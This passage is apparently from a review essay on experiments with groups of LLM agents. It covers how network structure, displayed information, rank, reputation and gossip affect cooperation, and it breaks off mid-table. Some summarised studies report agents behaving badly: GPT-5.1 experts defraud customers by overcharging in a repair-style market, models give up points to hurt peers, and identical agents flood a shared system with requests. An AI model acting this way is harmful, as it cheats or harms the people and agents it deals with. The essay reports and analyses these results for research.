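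The evidence against the barbell network is strong only in the public-goods game. In the other two games, the regular network did almost as badly, and chance could easily explain the gap between the two networks.

Ilami and Heydari think that harmful behaviour becomes established within each cluster because the bridge between them carries too little information. But every agent also received an anonymous summary of the whole group each round, so the bridge was not the only source of information about the other cluster. Their measure of how quickly behaviour spreads does not fit the results very well either. It ranks the regular network fastest and the barbell slowest, yet the two had similar results in the threshold and congestion games.

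#### Why clusters were supposed to help

The barbell's poor result runs against network reciprocity, a well-known idea in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply. The idea is that clusters protect cooperation because cooperators inside them mostly deal with one another.

Suppose agents stand in a ring, and each can pay 1 to give a neighbour 3. A cooperator between two cooperators receives 6 and pays 2, so it earns 4. A defector next to one cooperator earns 3, and a defector among defectors earns nothing. If agents copy whichever behaviour earns the most around them, cooperation may survive inside a cluster of cooperators. According to *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024), cooperation takes hold when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours. The ring meets this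 condition, because the ratio is 3 and each agent has two neighbours. However, the paper found that fixed networks did not stabilise cooperation among LLM agents.

Ilami and Heydari attribute the reversal to how their agents changed behaviour. Network reciprocity requires successful strategies to spread, but the agents could not see payoffs directly and mostly followed one another's actions and the group's feedback.

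A simpler reason not to expect clusters to help in their public-goods game is that all ten agents paid into and drew from the same pool. The clusters determined only who watched whom, so cooperators in one cluster could not keep the benefits among themselves. The experiment shows that clustered observation can do harm, but it does not test whether clustered interaction protects cooperation.

In theory, clusters do not necessarily help cooperation, even in interaction networks. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) cites Hauert and Doebeli, who found that spatial structure can inhibit cooperation in some games.

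*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* offers a closer test, because its agents played with the neighbours they observed and also saw their payoffs. The researchers ran Llama 4 on two networks that an earlier experiment had used with people. One was a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The agents cooperated 29 percent of the time in the lattice and 31 percent in the uneven network. People had also cooperated at similar rates in the two networks, 37 and 41 percent.

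Keeping the same neighbours seems to have increased cooperation more among people than among the agents. A fixed network gives cooperators time to find and support one another. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed neighbours than with neighbours that changed every round, in both kinds of network. With fixed neighbours, the Llama 4 agents cooperated about 5 points more in the lattice but about 5 points less in the uneven network.

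### Letting a controller choose what agents see

All the policies so far were set in advance. An operator could instead watch how the group behaves and adjust what each agent sees. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024), in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, built a controller that does this. It learned by trial and error, with the group's total score as its reward.

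Twenty agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players, with their neighbours in a random network. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors 1 each. If only one cooperated, it earned nothing and the defector earned 5. After the opening move, the controller could give an agent one of three things:

- what it and its partner did in their last encounter;
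- the last encounter plus how often each of the two had cooperated in the past;
- the last encounter plus how often the agent itself and its neighbours as a group had cooperated.

With the controller, agents cooperated 88 percent of the time on average, and every time by the last of 20 steps. They cooperated 76 percent of the time when always shown the neighbours' overall record, 62 percent when shown only the last encounter, and 11 percent when always shown the individual partner's record.

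The two kinds of history had opposite effects, although both described how often others had cooperated. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer memory of a partner makes agents less forgiving. The agents cooperated only about half the time on their first move, so many partners would have had a poor record from the start. An agent that saw only the last encounter could recover from these early defections, because it cooperated again about half the time after mutual defection. Averaging over many neighbours also makes any one partner's defections harder to notice.

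The researchers had first tested how single agents reacted to each kind of information. After mutual cooperation, an agent that saw only the last encounter cooperated again in all 100 trials. If it also read that its neighbours rarely cooperated, it defected in all 100. After mutual defection, an agent that saw only the last encounter cooperated in 49 of 100 trials, but it cooperated in all 100 if it also read that both it and its neighbours had often cooperated.

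This is another example of coupling, but in this model coupling could spread cooperation as well as defection. It also suggests that a controller might succeed by showing an agent its neighbours' record when the record is good and hiding it when it is bad. Agents that understood such a policy could learn to infer that a hidden record is bad. The experiment did not test this, because the agents did not know that a controller was choosing what they saw.

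Small changes in presentation affected the agents as much as the information itself did. When Chen and colleagues gave cooperation rates as numbers, the agents reacted abruptly around certain thresholds, such as 70 percent, so the researchers replaced the numbers with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". The agents also always defected on the opening move until the researchers added a sentence asking them to act as if they were taking part. They then cooperated on that move about half the time. A controller trained with one wording may therefore work badly with another.

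The study ran each policy only ten times and compared the controller only with fixed policies. Comparing it with a simple hand-written rule, or one that switched at random, would better test whether it had learned enough to justify the training. The later journal version, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Information Modulation*, presents the approach as a general way to govern groups of agents, but also tests it only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

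### When identical agents move together

Agents that share a model, instructions and circumstances may all reach the same decision without copying one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could exchange messages. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this result, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

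The same report gives other examples of this mechanism. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game together at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs. Each agent's attempt to get its own work done made sense only if the others did not do the same.

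The congestion game has the same problem. If all ten agents hear that the bar was crowded and stay home, they leave it empty, and if they all then return, they crowd it again. Ilami and Heydari's direct test suggests that this shared news mattered a good deal. Agents reacted more strongly to what unseen peers did than to what visible peers did, probably because the public attendance figure summarised the unseen peers' actions. An operator who removed every observation link would still leave that figure available to all the agents.

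Acting alike can help agents. In the stag hunt, the ten agents do best when they all make the same choice, and agents in a prisoner's dilemma would do well if they all cooperated at once. But when agents act alike, a mistake made by one is likely to be made by all, leaving none to offset it.

In the lattice experiment described in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, individual cooperation rates varied more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, than among Llama 4 agents, with 7. Changing the randomness of the model's answers did not noticeably widen the agents' spread, and giving them short backstories, such as being a student, did not change the results. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought the group closer to human behaviour in some respects, but the remaining agents still responded to their neighbours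 differently from people.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and often different underlying models. That seems likely, though the backstory test suggests that superficial differences may not be enough.

When agents reason alike, it is also harder to tell whether they are influencing one another. Suppose all eleven sellers' agents in the small market lower their asking prices in the same hour. They may have seen one another's prices, or they may have read the same market news and drawn the same conclusion. The operator could test this by hiding rivals' prices from a randomly chosen half of the agents. If both halves still cut their prices together, watching one another was probably not the cause.

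## Experiments that reveal what others earn or own

Ilami and Heydari hid payoffs so that their agents could react only to what others did. Other experiments show agents what their peers earned or own, which comes closer to isolating the effect of comparison. But agents can usually use these figures for practical purposes too. In the game with the largest effects, for example, they can steal their neighbours' wealth.

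### When agents can see their neighbours' resources

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini compete in a game about a shared environment. Each agent began with 5 black blocks for polluting industry, 10 green blocks for clean industry and 5 red blocks for military force. The agents were connected in a random network, with about five neighbours each. In each of up to 40 turns, an agent could build more blocks and attack one neighbour.

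The agents also shared a stock of brown blocks that represented the biosphere. Black blocks used it up, and so did any red blocks an agent held in excess of its green ones. If the stock ran out, everyone lost. The prompt led the agents to believe, wrongly, that they could replenish it.

In 48 runs, agents saw how many blocks of each colour their neighbours held. In another 48, they saw only their own blocks and their neighbours' identification numbers. Each set included one run for every pairing of six starting biosphere sizes with eight combinations of communication rules.

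When agents could see their neighbours' stocks, attacks nearly tripled. Yet the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5 to 22.6 percent, and about twice as many runs ended in coexistence, meaning that several agents lasted until the final turn. With the largest starting biosphere, agents coexisted in all eight runs when stocks were visible and in five of eight when they were hidden.

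Fighting can protect the biosphere because it destroys red blocks. An attacker wins if it has more red blocks than the defender. Both then lose as many red blocks as the defender had, and the attacker can seize one industrial block, black ones first, for each red block it has left.

Suppose two neighbouring agents each hold 5 black and 10 green blocks, and the first has 20 red blocks while the second has 15. If each black block and each surplus red block uses up one brown block per turn, the first agent uses 15 and the second uses 10, for a total of 25. If the first then attacks, both lose 15 red blocks, and the attacker uses its remaining 5 to seize the defender's 5 black blocks. Neither then has surplus red blocks, so the pair uses 10 brown blocks per turn.

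Early fights don't help in this way, because agents start with more green blocks than red. But visible stocks may also slow the arms race. An agent that sees a neighbour with 6 red blocks needs only 6 to hold it off, while one that can't see its neighbour's stock may build many more to be safe. The researchers recorded the stocks each turn, so they could check how much each effect contributed.

Attacks can also protect the biosphere by leaving fewer agents to use it up. In later runs, all with visible stocks, the researchers compared groups that could announce their next attack with groups that could not. Announcements cut the share of runs ending in extinction from 40 to 7 percent, although attacks rose from 303 to 334 per run and average survival fell from 0.65 to 0.35.

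In the first 96 runs, average survival was 0.55 whether or not agents saw their neighbours' stocks. This seems too high for the hidden-stock runs, since 39 of those 48 ended in extinction. If everyone in those 39 runs counted as dead, average survival with hidden stocks could not exceed 9/48, or 0.19. The figure probably counts agents that nobody had eliminated when the biosphere ran out. If so, a run that collapses early with 11 of 20 agents remaining scores 0.55, the same as a run in which 11 of 20 reach the final turn, though only the second ends in coexistence.

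The rise in attacks is also smaller than it looks, because Bhandary and colleagues counted attacks over a whole run. Runs lasted longer when stocks were visible, which gave agents more turns to attack. Because the researchers ran each combination only once, they treated these results as exploratory.

#### Threats, targets or comparisons?

Agents saw all of a neighbour's stocks together, so they could use this information to spot a threat, choose a target or compare themselves with others. Suppose an agent with 8 red blocks has two neighbours. One has 3 red blocks and 12 industrial blocks, and the other has 7 red and 20 industrial. Attacking the first would gain the agent 5 industrial blocks, and attacking the second only 1. An agent seeking gains would therefore attack the poorer neighbour, while one reacting to a threat, or to being poorer, would attack the richer one.

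Agents probably used the information about each other's stocks mainly to choose whom to attack. Attacks were rare when agents could not tell whom they could beat, and the rules reward attacks on weak neighbours. Counting attacks by the target's strength and wealth would test this explanation. A new experiment could go further by showing some agents only their neighbours' red blocks and others only how their own total wealth ranks.

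Bhandary and colleagues also tested showing agents how many brown blocks were left, which does not reveal how an agent compares with others. They ran each condition five times. When the biosphere started with 10,000 blocks, groups that saw the count had 57 percent left at the end, compared with 73 percent for groups that did not. With 2,000 blocks, attacks fell from 284 to 223 per run when agents saw the count, but every run still ended in extinction. According to the abstract, showing the count reduced depletion, but the result for the larger biosphere contradicts this. The researchers suggest that agents used the blocks less carefully once they knew there were plenty. Information can therefore harm a group even when it does not let agents compare themselves with one another.

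### Visible wealth in simulated groups of people

One task in *Bias Cascade* comes closer to pure comparison. It reruns the experiment by Nishi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they could see their neighbours' wealth. Eight agents interacted for five rounds, once with wealth visible and once with it hidden. Each agent received the personality scores, age and education level of a real survey respondent. The researchers ran five groups with each of eight models, which gave 40 comparisons between visible and hidden wealth.

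In the LLM groups, visible wealth had an effect in the same direction as in the human study in 12 of 40 comparisons, the opposite effect in 21 and no effect in 7.

These results don't show that visible wealth is good for groups of LLM agents. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 12 would occur about one time in six. The scoring also assigned a direction to almost any difference, however small, so many of the 21 reversals may be trivial.

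All eight models in the benchmark were better at predicting human results than at reproducing them. Across all 30 tasks, the best model, GLM-5.3, predicted the direction of the human result 92 percent of the time, but groups of its agents reproduced it only 66 percent of the time. Agents following simple written rules reproduced it 91 percent of the time, so the human results were achievable in these tasks.

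Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before each simulation made little difference. Its score, the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, rose from 0.453 to 0.520, which could be due to chance. Rewording the instruction that set the agents' role had a larger effect. One paraphrase lowered the score to 0.220 and another raised it to 0.593.

In another task from the same benchmark, the record of market prices was either public or private. The effect had the same direction in LLM groups as in human groups in 30 of 40 comparisons. LLM agents may therefore resemble people more in how they respond to useful price data than in how they respond to others' wealth. But the two tasks use different games, so the type of data may not explain the difference.

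### Being behind

The point-sharing game in *neuralFOMO*, with its news of leading or lagging, tested reactions to relative standing more directly. In one version, the options were:

| Option | Model's points | Peer's points |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

A model that maximizes only its own points picks A. Picking B earns it 1 point less but turns a deficit of 2 into a lead of 3. Picking D widens the lead to 5, but the model loses a point instead of gaining 5.

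Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that hurt the peer, even when they also hurt itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B whatever they learned about their rank, so their choices may show a preference for being ahead, but not a reaction to that information. In another version of the experiment, a Qwen model gave up four points to reduce its peer's score, but only after seeing the peer make an aggressive choice, so it may have been retaliating.

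The study's scores do not isolate the effect of learning one's rank, because they average choices the model made before and after learning it. The researchers describe one score as a measure of self-interest, but it is zero when the model takes as many points as it can and rises as the model gives points up.

The study also used questionnaires about envy, but the answers predicted behaviour poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most clearly hostile answers on one questionnaire, yet in the game it mostly weighed its own points against its standing and adjusted to its opponent.

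#### Unequal splits

Tests of unequal splits also show no general pattern of envy. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the weights in Fehr and Schmidt's fairness formula for Gemma, a Google model. The weight on having less than others was about 0.454, and the weight on having more was about 0.542. People usually put more weight on having less.

The first estimate is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behaviour in an ultimatum game, where the model accepted any positive offer. Under the standard formula, a responder with a weight of 0.454 would refuse anything below about 24 percent of the sum, and one that accepts every positive offer should have a weight near zero.

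*Outraged AI* (2025) found much harsher reactions. GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models could pay to punish unfair splits, and all four did so more often than people. People punished more as the split became more uneven and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high up to 20–10. The models also responded less to the cost than people did.

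This pattern looks more like applying a rule against unequal splits than weighing how far behind someone is. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, by contrast, a gap of 10 lowers utility five times as much as a gap of 2.

Experiments that show agents their peers' earnings also tend to make those figures useful to the agents. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, agents saw their neighbours' gains scaled to their own number of connections. If a neighbour earned 10 from two connections, an agent with five connections saw a gain of 25. This scaling makes the comparison fairer, but it also gives the agent a rough estimate of what it could have earned at the neighbour's rate.

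None of these experiments varied informative and comparative content separately, and no published experiment with LLM agents seems to have done so. Nikiforakis's experiment with people kept the information the same and changed only its format, and no published experiment seems to have repeated it with LLM agents.

### An experiment that would separate prices from rank

The small market could provide such a test, with four versions of the same negotiation in which the seller's agent sees recent settled prices, its profit rank, both, or neither. But in the market as first described, the agent could partly infer each kind of data from the other.

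This overlap would be smaller if the seller's agent were making its first sale, because it would have no earlier price to compare with the list. It would shrink further if the agent did not know what the listed sellers' items had cost them, because it could not work out their profits.

Third, the operator would give each of the eleven sellers a different bonus, from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 100, assigned at random and counted as profit. The agents would know this. A seller can earn at most 40 from a single sale, so the bonuses alone would determine the ranking. A seller in last place would know that it was behind, but it could learn nothing about buyers from its rank.

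A simple program could play the buyer, so that only the seller's information changed between versions. The program would never pay more than 100 and would make a final offer of 75 if the talks had not produced a deal. The researchers would record the seller's first asking price, whether it accepted the final offer, its profit and the total welfare. The versions with less information would need irrelevant text to make them as long as the others.

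The first asking price could separate several explanations. The numbers below are invented, and the last two columns describe a seller in last place.

| How the agent uses the data | Neither | Prices only | Rank only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learns from prices and ignores rank | 95 | 88 | 95 | 88 |
| Mistakes a low rank for news about buyers | 95 | 88 | 99 | 88 |
| Reacts to the low rank itself | 95 | 88 | 99 | 92 |

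When the agent sees no prices, a low rank raises the asking price by 4 in both the second and third rows. When the agent does see prices, a low rank has this effect in the third row but not the second. An experiment that only added rank to a market without prices would therefore give the same result under both explanations, so all four versions are necessary.

Some sellers should also learn that they are in first place. If they raise their asking prices as much as those in last place, the mention of a ranking probably matters more than being behind.

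#### Testing for envy

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent that dislikes being behind should accept the same 75 as a selfish agent, because refusing a deal only leaves it further behind the richer sellers, as the earlier example with ten of them showed. A higher asking price would therefore suggest some reaction to rank other than a dislike of being behind.

A separate choice would test for envy more directly. After the talks, the seller in last place could pay 1 to reduce the top seller's bonus by 30. That would cut the average profit of the ten other sellers by 3, so the gap between that average and the last-place seller's profit would narrow by 2. A selfish agent would keep its money. Under the formula, an agent would pay if its weight on being behind exceeded 0.5, so one with Gemma's estimated weight would narrowly decline.

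The researchers could then raise the price of the reduction to 3. Paying would then lower the seller's own profit and the others' average by the same amount, so the gap would stay the same and no weight in the formula could justify paying. An agent that still paid might be trying to lower the leader's profit in particular, or it might have concluded that the researchers expected it to use the option.

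### Preference, imitation or inference

Even a clear reaction to rank could have several causes. The agent might have a stable tendency to give up profit for a higher rank, which would count as a preference whether or not the model has feelings. It might be imitating how people in its training text react to rank. Or it might have inferred from the prompt that its task is to beat the others.

Models sometimes copy human choices that offer no useful guidance. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two fictional currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. People chose the larger amount each time, so their choices don't show that they like Tenits better. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as they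 did when told that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas.

In another experiment, two models read about how people responded to gambles with possible losses. Both became more cautious after reading about cautious people and less cautious after reading about bold ones. Whether the report covered 43 people or 10,583 made almost no difference.

The researchers then gave the models the abstracts of published papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After reading about strong loss aversion, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as much as gains, even though the paper described the tendency as a bias. After reading about very weak loss aversion, it weighted losses 1.04 times as much. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may have encouraged them to copy what they read.

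These results also make the proposed test harder to interpret, because a seller's agent that asks for 88 after reading that others settled at 88 may be copying the number without working out what a buyer would pay. The test should therefore show some agents prices from an unrelated market. If those prices change their requests just as much, the agents are not using the list to learn about buyers.

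The evidence for imitation comes mostly from single decisions in which the prompt describes what people do. An agent shown only a rank gets no such description, so it would have to draw on its training. *Bias Cascade* gives reason to doubt that it would do so reliably, because the models often failed to behave as people did even when they could predict the human results.

Varying the cost would not distinguish a real preference for standing from imitation either. A real preference should weaken as it becomes more expensive to satisfy, but imitation can weaken too. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment, 37.5 percent of agents followed people's preferred currency when doing so cost nothing, and 17 percent did so when it halved their expected payoff.

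In a better test of imitation, researchers would tell some last-placed sellers that people in their position usually raised their asking prices, and tell others that people usually lowered them. If the agents followed whichever report they read, imitation would be a strong explanation. If they raised their prices in both cases and under several wordings, a stable preference would become more plausible.

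The simplest explanation for some existing results may be that the models inferred they were supposed to compete. The prompt in *neuralFOMO* included a description of a 100-point evaluation and whether the model was leading or lagging, so a model could reasonably conclude that it was in a contest. A real operator that publishes a leaderboard may also want its agents to compete, in which case agents that react to rank would be interpreting the task correctly.

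To test this, the researchers could tell half the agents that their owner keeps only the profit and that rank has no consequences. If the reaction disappeared, the agents had probably treated rank as part of their goal, although an agent with a preference for standing might also follow such an instruction. If agents are misreading their task, an operator that wants to publish a ranking without provoking harder bargaining may only need to add a sentence of instruction. If they react however the operator words the prompt, the operator may have to hide the ranking or use another model.

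## Reputation, gossip and withheld information

Profits and ranks show an agent how it compares with others. A record of past behavior mainly helps it predict what a new partner will do, and can also give agents a reason to treat their current partners well.

### How a record reaches a new partner

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied this in the donation game, with a cost of 1 to the donor and a benefit of 5 to the recipient. No two agents meet twice. News of a donation travels in four steps:

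- Agent A decides whether to pay 1 so that agent B receives 5.
- B sees what A did and writes a public message about it.
- The message goes into a log that every agent can read.
- On A's next turn, A is the recipient. Its new partner, C, reads the log and decides whether to give A 5.

Suppose every donor helps unless the log shows that the recipient once refused to help. If A always helps, it pays 1, receives 5 on its next turn, pays 1 again, and so on. If A gives each turn γ times as much weight as the one before, helping is worth

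−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²),

where c is the cost and b the benefit. Refusing saves A the cost but earns it nothing afterwards, so it is worth 0. Helping is therefore better when γ is greater than c/b, the same ratio that determines how widely a record must spread. With these numbers, A has to value its next turn at least a fifth as much as the current one.

The argument fails if agents know when the game will end. A selfish donor refuses to give in the last round because its reputation will no longer matter. Donors in the round before can predict this, so they have no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

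Zhu and colleagues' proof that truthful gossip can sustain cooperation does not account for the risk that punishing a refuser damages the punisher's own reputation. If donor C refuses to give to an agent that has itself refused to give, that agent will truthfully report C's refusal, so C would do better to give up 1 now and keep receiving 5 later. Cooperation can still hold if the report explains why C refused and later donors accept that reason.

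### What gossip did among LLM agents

Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) was an early experiment with LLM agents. According to a summary in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), cooperation differed between models, and letting agents give up resources to punish one another had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues point out that these agents had central access to information about others' dealings and that the game had a fixed end. Purely selfish agents should never help in such a game, so any cooperation must have come from something other than self-interest.

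Zhu and colleagues gave their agents no central record and told them the game would continue indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 rounds. Each group had nine copies of one model, and the researchers told every agent to care only about its own payoff. After each donation or refusal, the recipient picked one of five tones (praise, neutral, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism) and wrote a message of up to 150 words. Agents in the comparison groups wrote no messages.

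The researchers also ran a two-way version with five agents, in which both partners decided at the same time whether to pay 1 to give the other 5. The table shows how often agents helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Donation game, no gossip | Donation game, gossip | Two-way game, no gossip | Two-way game, gossip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
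| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The results for o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 are the most convincing. Both went from never helping to almost always helping once gossip was possible. When the researchers told agents that the donation game would end after 36 rounds, both almost stopped helping again, even with gossip, so they seem to have helped because a good reputation was useful to them. With the same information, GPT-4o mini still helped 96 percent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54 percent, so their cooperation probably had other causes as well.

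Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst overall. One of its written explanations for refusing was that its current choice could not affect later rewards, although its partner was about to publish a message about it. Llama 4 Maverick also failed in the two-way game. In another game, an investor could give money to a partner, the experimenter tripled it, and the partner chose how much to return. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite invested nothing even with gossip, while the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 invested nothing without gossip and 70 percent of its money with it.

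Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning cooperate when it benefits them, but their comparison of reasoning and chat models only partly supports this. In the donation game with gossip, the four models they class as reasoning models helped 85 percent of the time on average, and the four chat models 87 percent. In the two-way game, the reasoning models averaged 79 percent and the chat models 51 percent.

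The instructions may also have made reputation easier to notice than it would be in a real market. When gossip was possible, the researchers told donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message visible to all future agents. When it wasn't, they told donors that nobody else would learn of their choice. In practice, an agent may have to work out for itself that a customer is likely to leave a review.

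Free text seemed to help agents cooperate. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told agents which number was good. Even then, several models helped less often than with written gossip. Free text can include the reason an agent refused to help, though the experiment does not show that agents used it that way.

### Reputation compared with contracts and mediators

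*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other arrangements and found much weaker effects. It ran four social dilemmas with a mix of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. On its scoring scale, 0 is the result when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---:|
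| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that agents may let decide for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation among selfish agents, but some are much easier to use. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns nothing. If both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Neither agent then needs to know anything about the other's past.

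With reputation, an agent has to read its partner's history, guess what it means for the partner's next move and consider how later partners will judge its own response. In 58 percent of the reasoning the researchers examined for reputation, the models wrote that they were unsure what others intended. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Timing may explain part of that difference, since partners without a record appear at the start, before anyone has had a bad experience. Still, a record of cooperation did little to make partners cooperate. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise cooperated least when they always saw their partner's individual record.

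The score was 0.09 lower with the fuller records, possibly because more history can confuse agents, but this gap is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination only three times.

In the later essay *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that reputation may have lagged partly because agents had no way to agree on how to interpret the histories. Zhu and colleagues' agents had more help with interpretation because they read verdicts such as praise or criticism. They also played only with copies of themselves, and each point they gave up produced five for the partner, compared with two in Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Any of these differences could explain why gossip worked so much better than records. Giving the same mixed group either raw histories or written verdicts would show how much the verdicts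 matter.

#### When customers can't recognise fraud

Reputation also depends on whether the victim notices the misconduct. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran markets in which GPT-5.1 agents played experts and customers. As in a car repair, the customer can't tell whether their problem is large or small. A treatment that costs the expert 2 solves only small problems, while one that costs 6 solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer.

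The customer can see whether the treatment worked but cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have worked too. An expert can therefore give the cheap treatment for a small problem and charge for the expensive one, and the customer will still remember the expert as competent.

Four experts and four customers traded for 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise experts they had used before. This often reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment slightly, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on welfare. The experts' instructions had a larger effect. Experts told to care about equality or total welfare rarely defrauded anyone, while default and self-interested experts kept cheating. Customers mostly chose by price and paid little attention to what an expert stood to gain from cheating.

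This is a narrow test of reputation, because each customer knew only its own history with an expert and could not warn the others. The number of rounds was also fixed, so in theory selfish experts had no reason to protect their reputations. Erlei and Meub nevertheless note that the benefits of reputation were more stable in comparable experiments with people.

### Who deserves a good name?

Observers who see the same act may judge it differently. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 LLMs 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. The models were told whether the other person had a good or bad reputation and had to label the potential helper good or bad.

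Nearly all the models agreed when the other person had a good name: helping was good and refusing was bad. They disagreed about how to treat someone with a bad name. The four standard rules for such cases lead to very different amounts of cooperation in Pires and colleagues' simulation, in which 100 individuals copy successful strategies and everyone shares the same opinions:

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
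|---|---|---|---:|
| Stern Judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image Score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and newer and larger versions were usually closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. Shunning does badly because anyone who deals with a person of bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, so a few bad reputations can spread through the whole population.

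The ranking changes when each individual keeps a private opinion. Under Stern Judging, a single disagreement can produce many more. Suppose agent X thinks the buyer's agent in the small market is dishonest and agent Y thinks it is honest. When a seller refuses to deal with that buyer, X approves of the seller and Y disapproves. When a second buyer then trades with the seller, X approves of the second buyer, but Y thinks the second buyer has rewarded a bad seller. X and Y now disagree about three agents, although both saw the same events and applied the same rule.

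Image Score prevents this because X and Y both condemn the seller's refusal, whatever they think of the buyer. Their shared judgment may be unfair to the seller. In the simulation with private opinions, the rule taken from Llama 3.3 70B produced almost no cooperation, while the rule from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to Image Score, still produced a moderate amount.

Agents could be in the same position if their owners used different models, or if one model judged similar cases inconsistently. Pires and colleagues found that nearly all the models' verdicts varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and even more with the setting. Grok 2 was especially sensitive to such details. But the simulated individuals were simple programs meant to represent people, so the cooperation figures don't predict what a group of LLM agents would do.

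Telling the tested models to maximise cooperation moved them towards Image Score, which does better when opinions are private but is not the best rule for a public system. An operator of a public record might do better to tell the model which judging rule to use, for example that refusing a known cheat does not count against a seller.

Gossip can also bring private opinions closer together. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), reinforcement-learning agents averaged their opinions with those of nearby agents. If two agents rate a peer at +1 and another rates it at −1, all three raters move to 1/3. *Gossip Agents* reports that how far opinions spread affected cooperation in two games. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, gossip also raised rewards and made the agents more peaceful. These agents received an extra reward for a good reputation, so information alone may not have the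 same effect. Averaging can also lead a group to agree on a false opinion.

### Do agents share when it costs them nothing?

All these systems depend on agents passing on what they know. Yadav and colleagues tested whether agents do this when they have no reason to hold back. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. An agent could ask others for pieces it lacked, send them copies of its own for free and submit finished tasks. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

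A simple program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted tasks immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, and the weaker o3-mini completed 103. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies. A poor result with automated requests points to a failure to reply, while a poor result with automated replies points to a failure to ask or to submit.

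They also tried two remedies. One was an explicit protocol that told agents to ask for everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit at once. The other was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number the simple program completed.

| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Protocol | Bonus |
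|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
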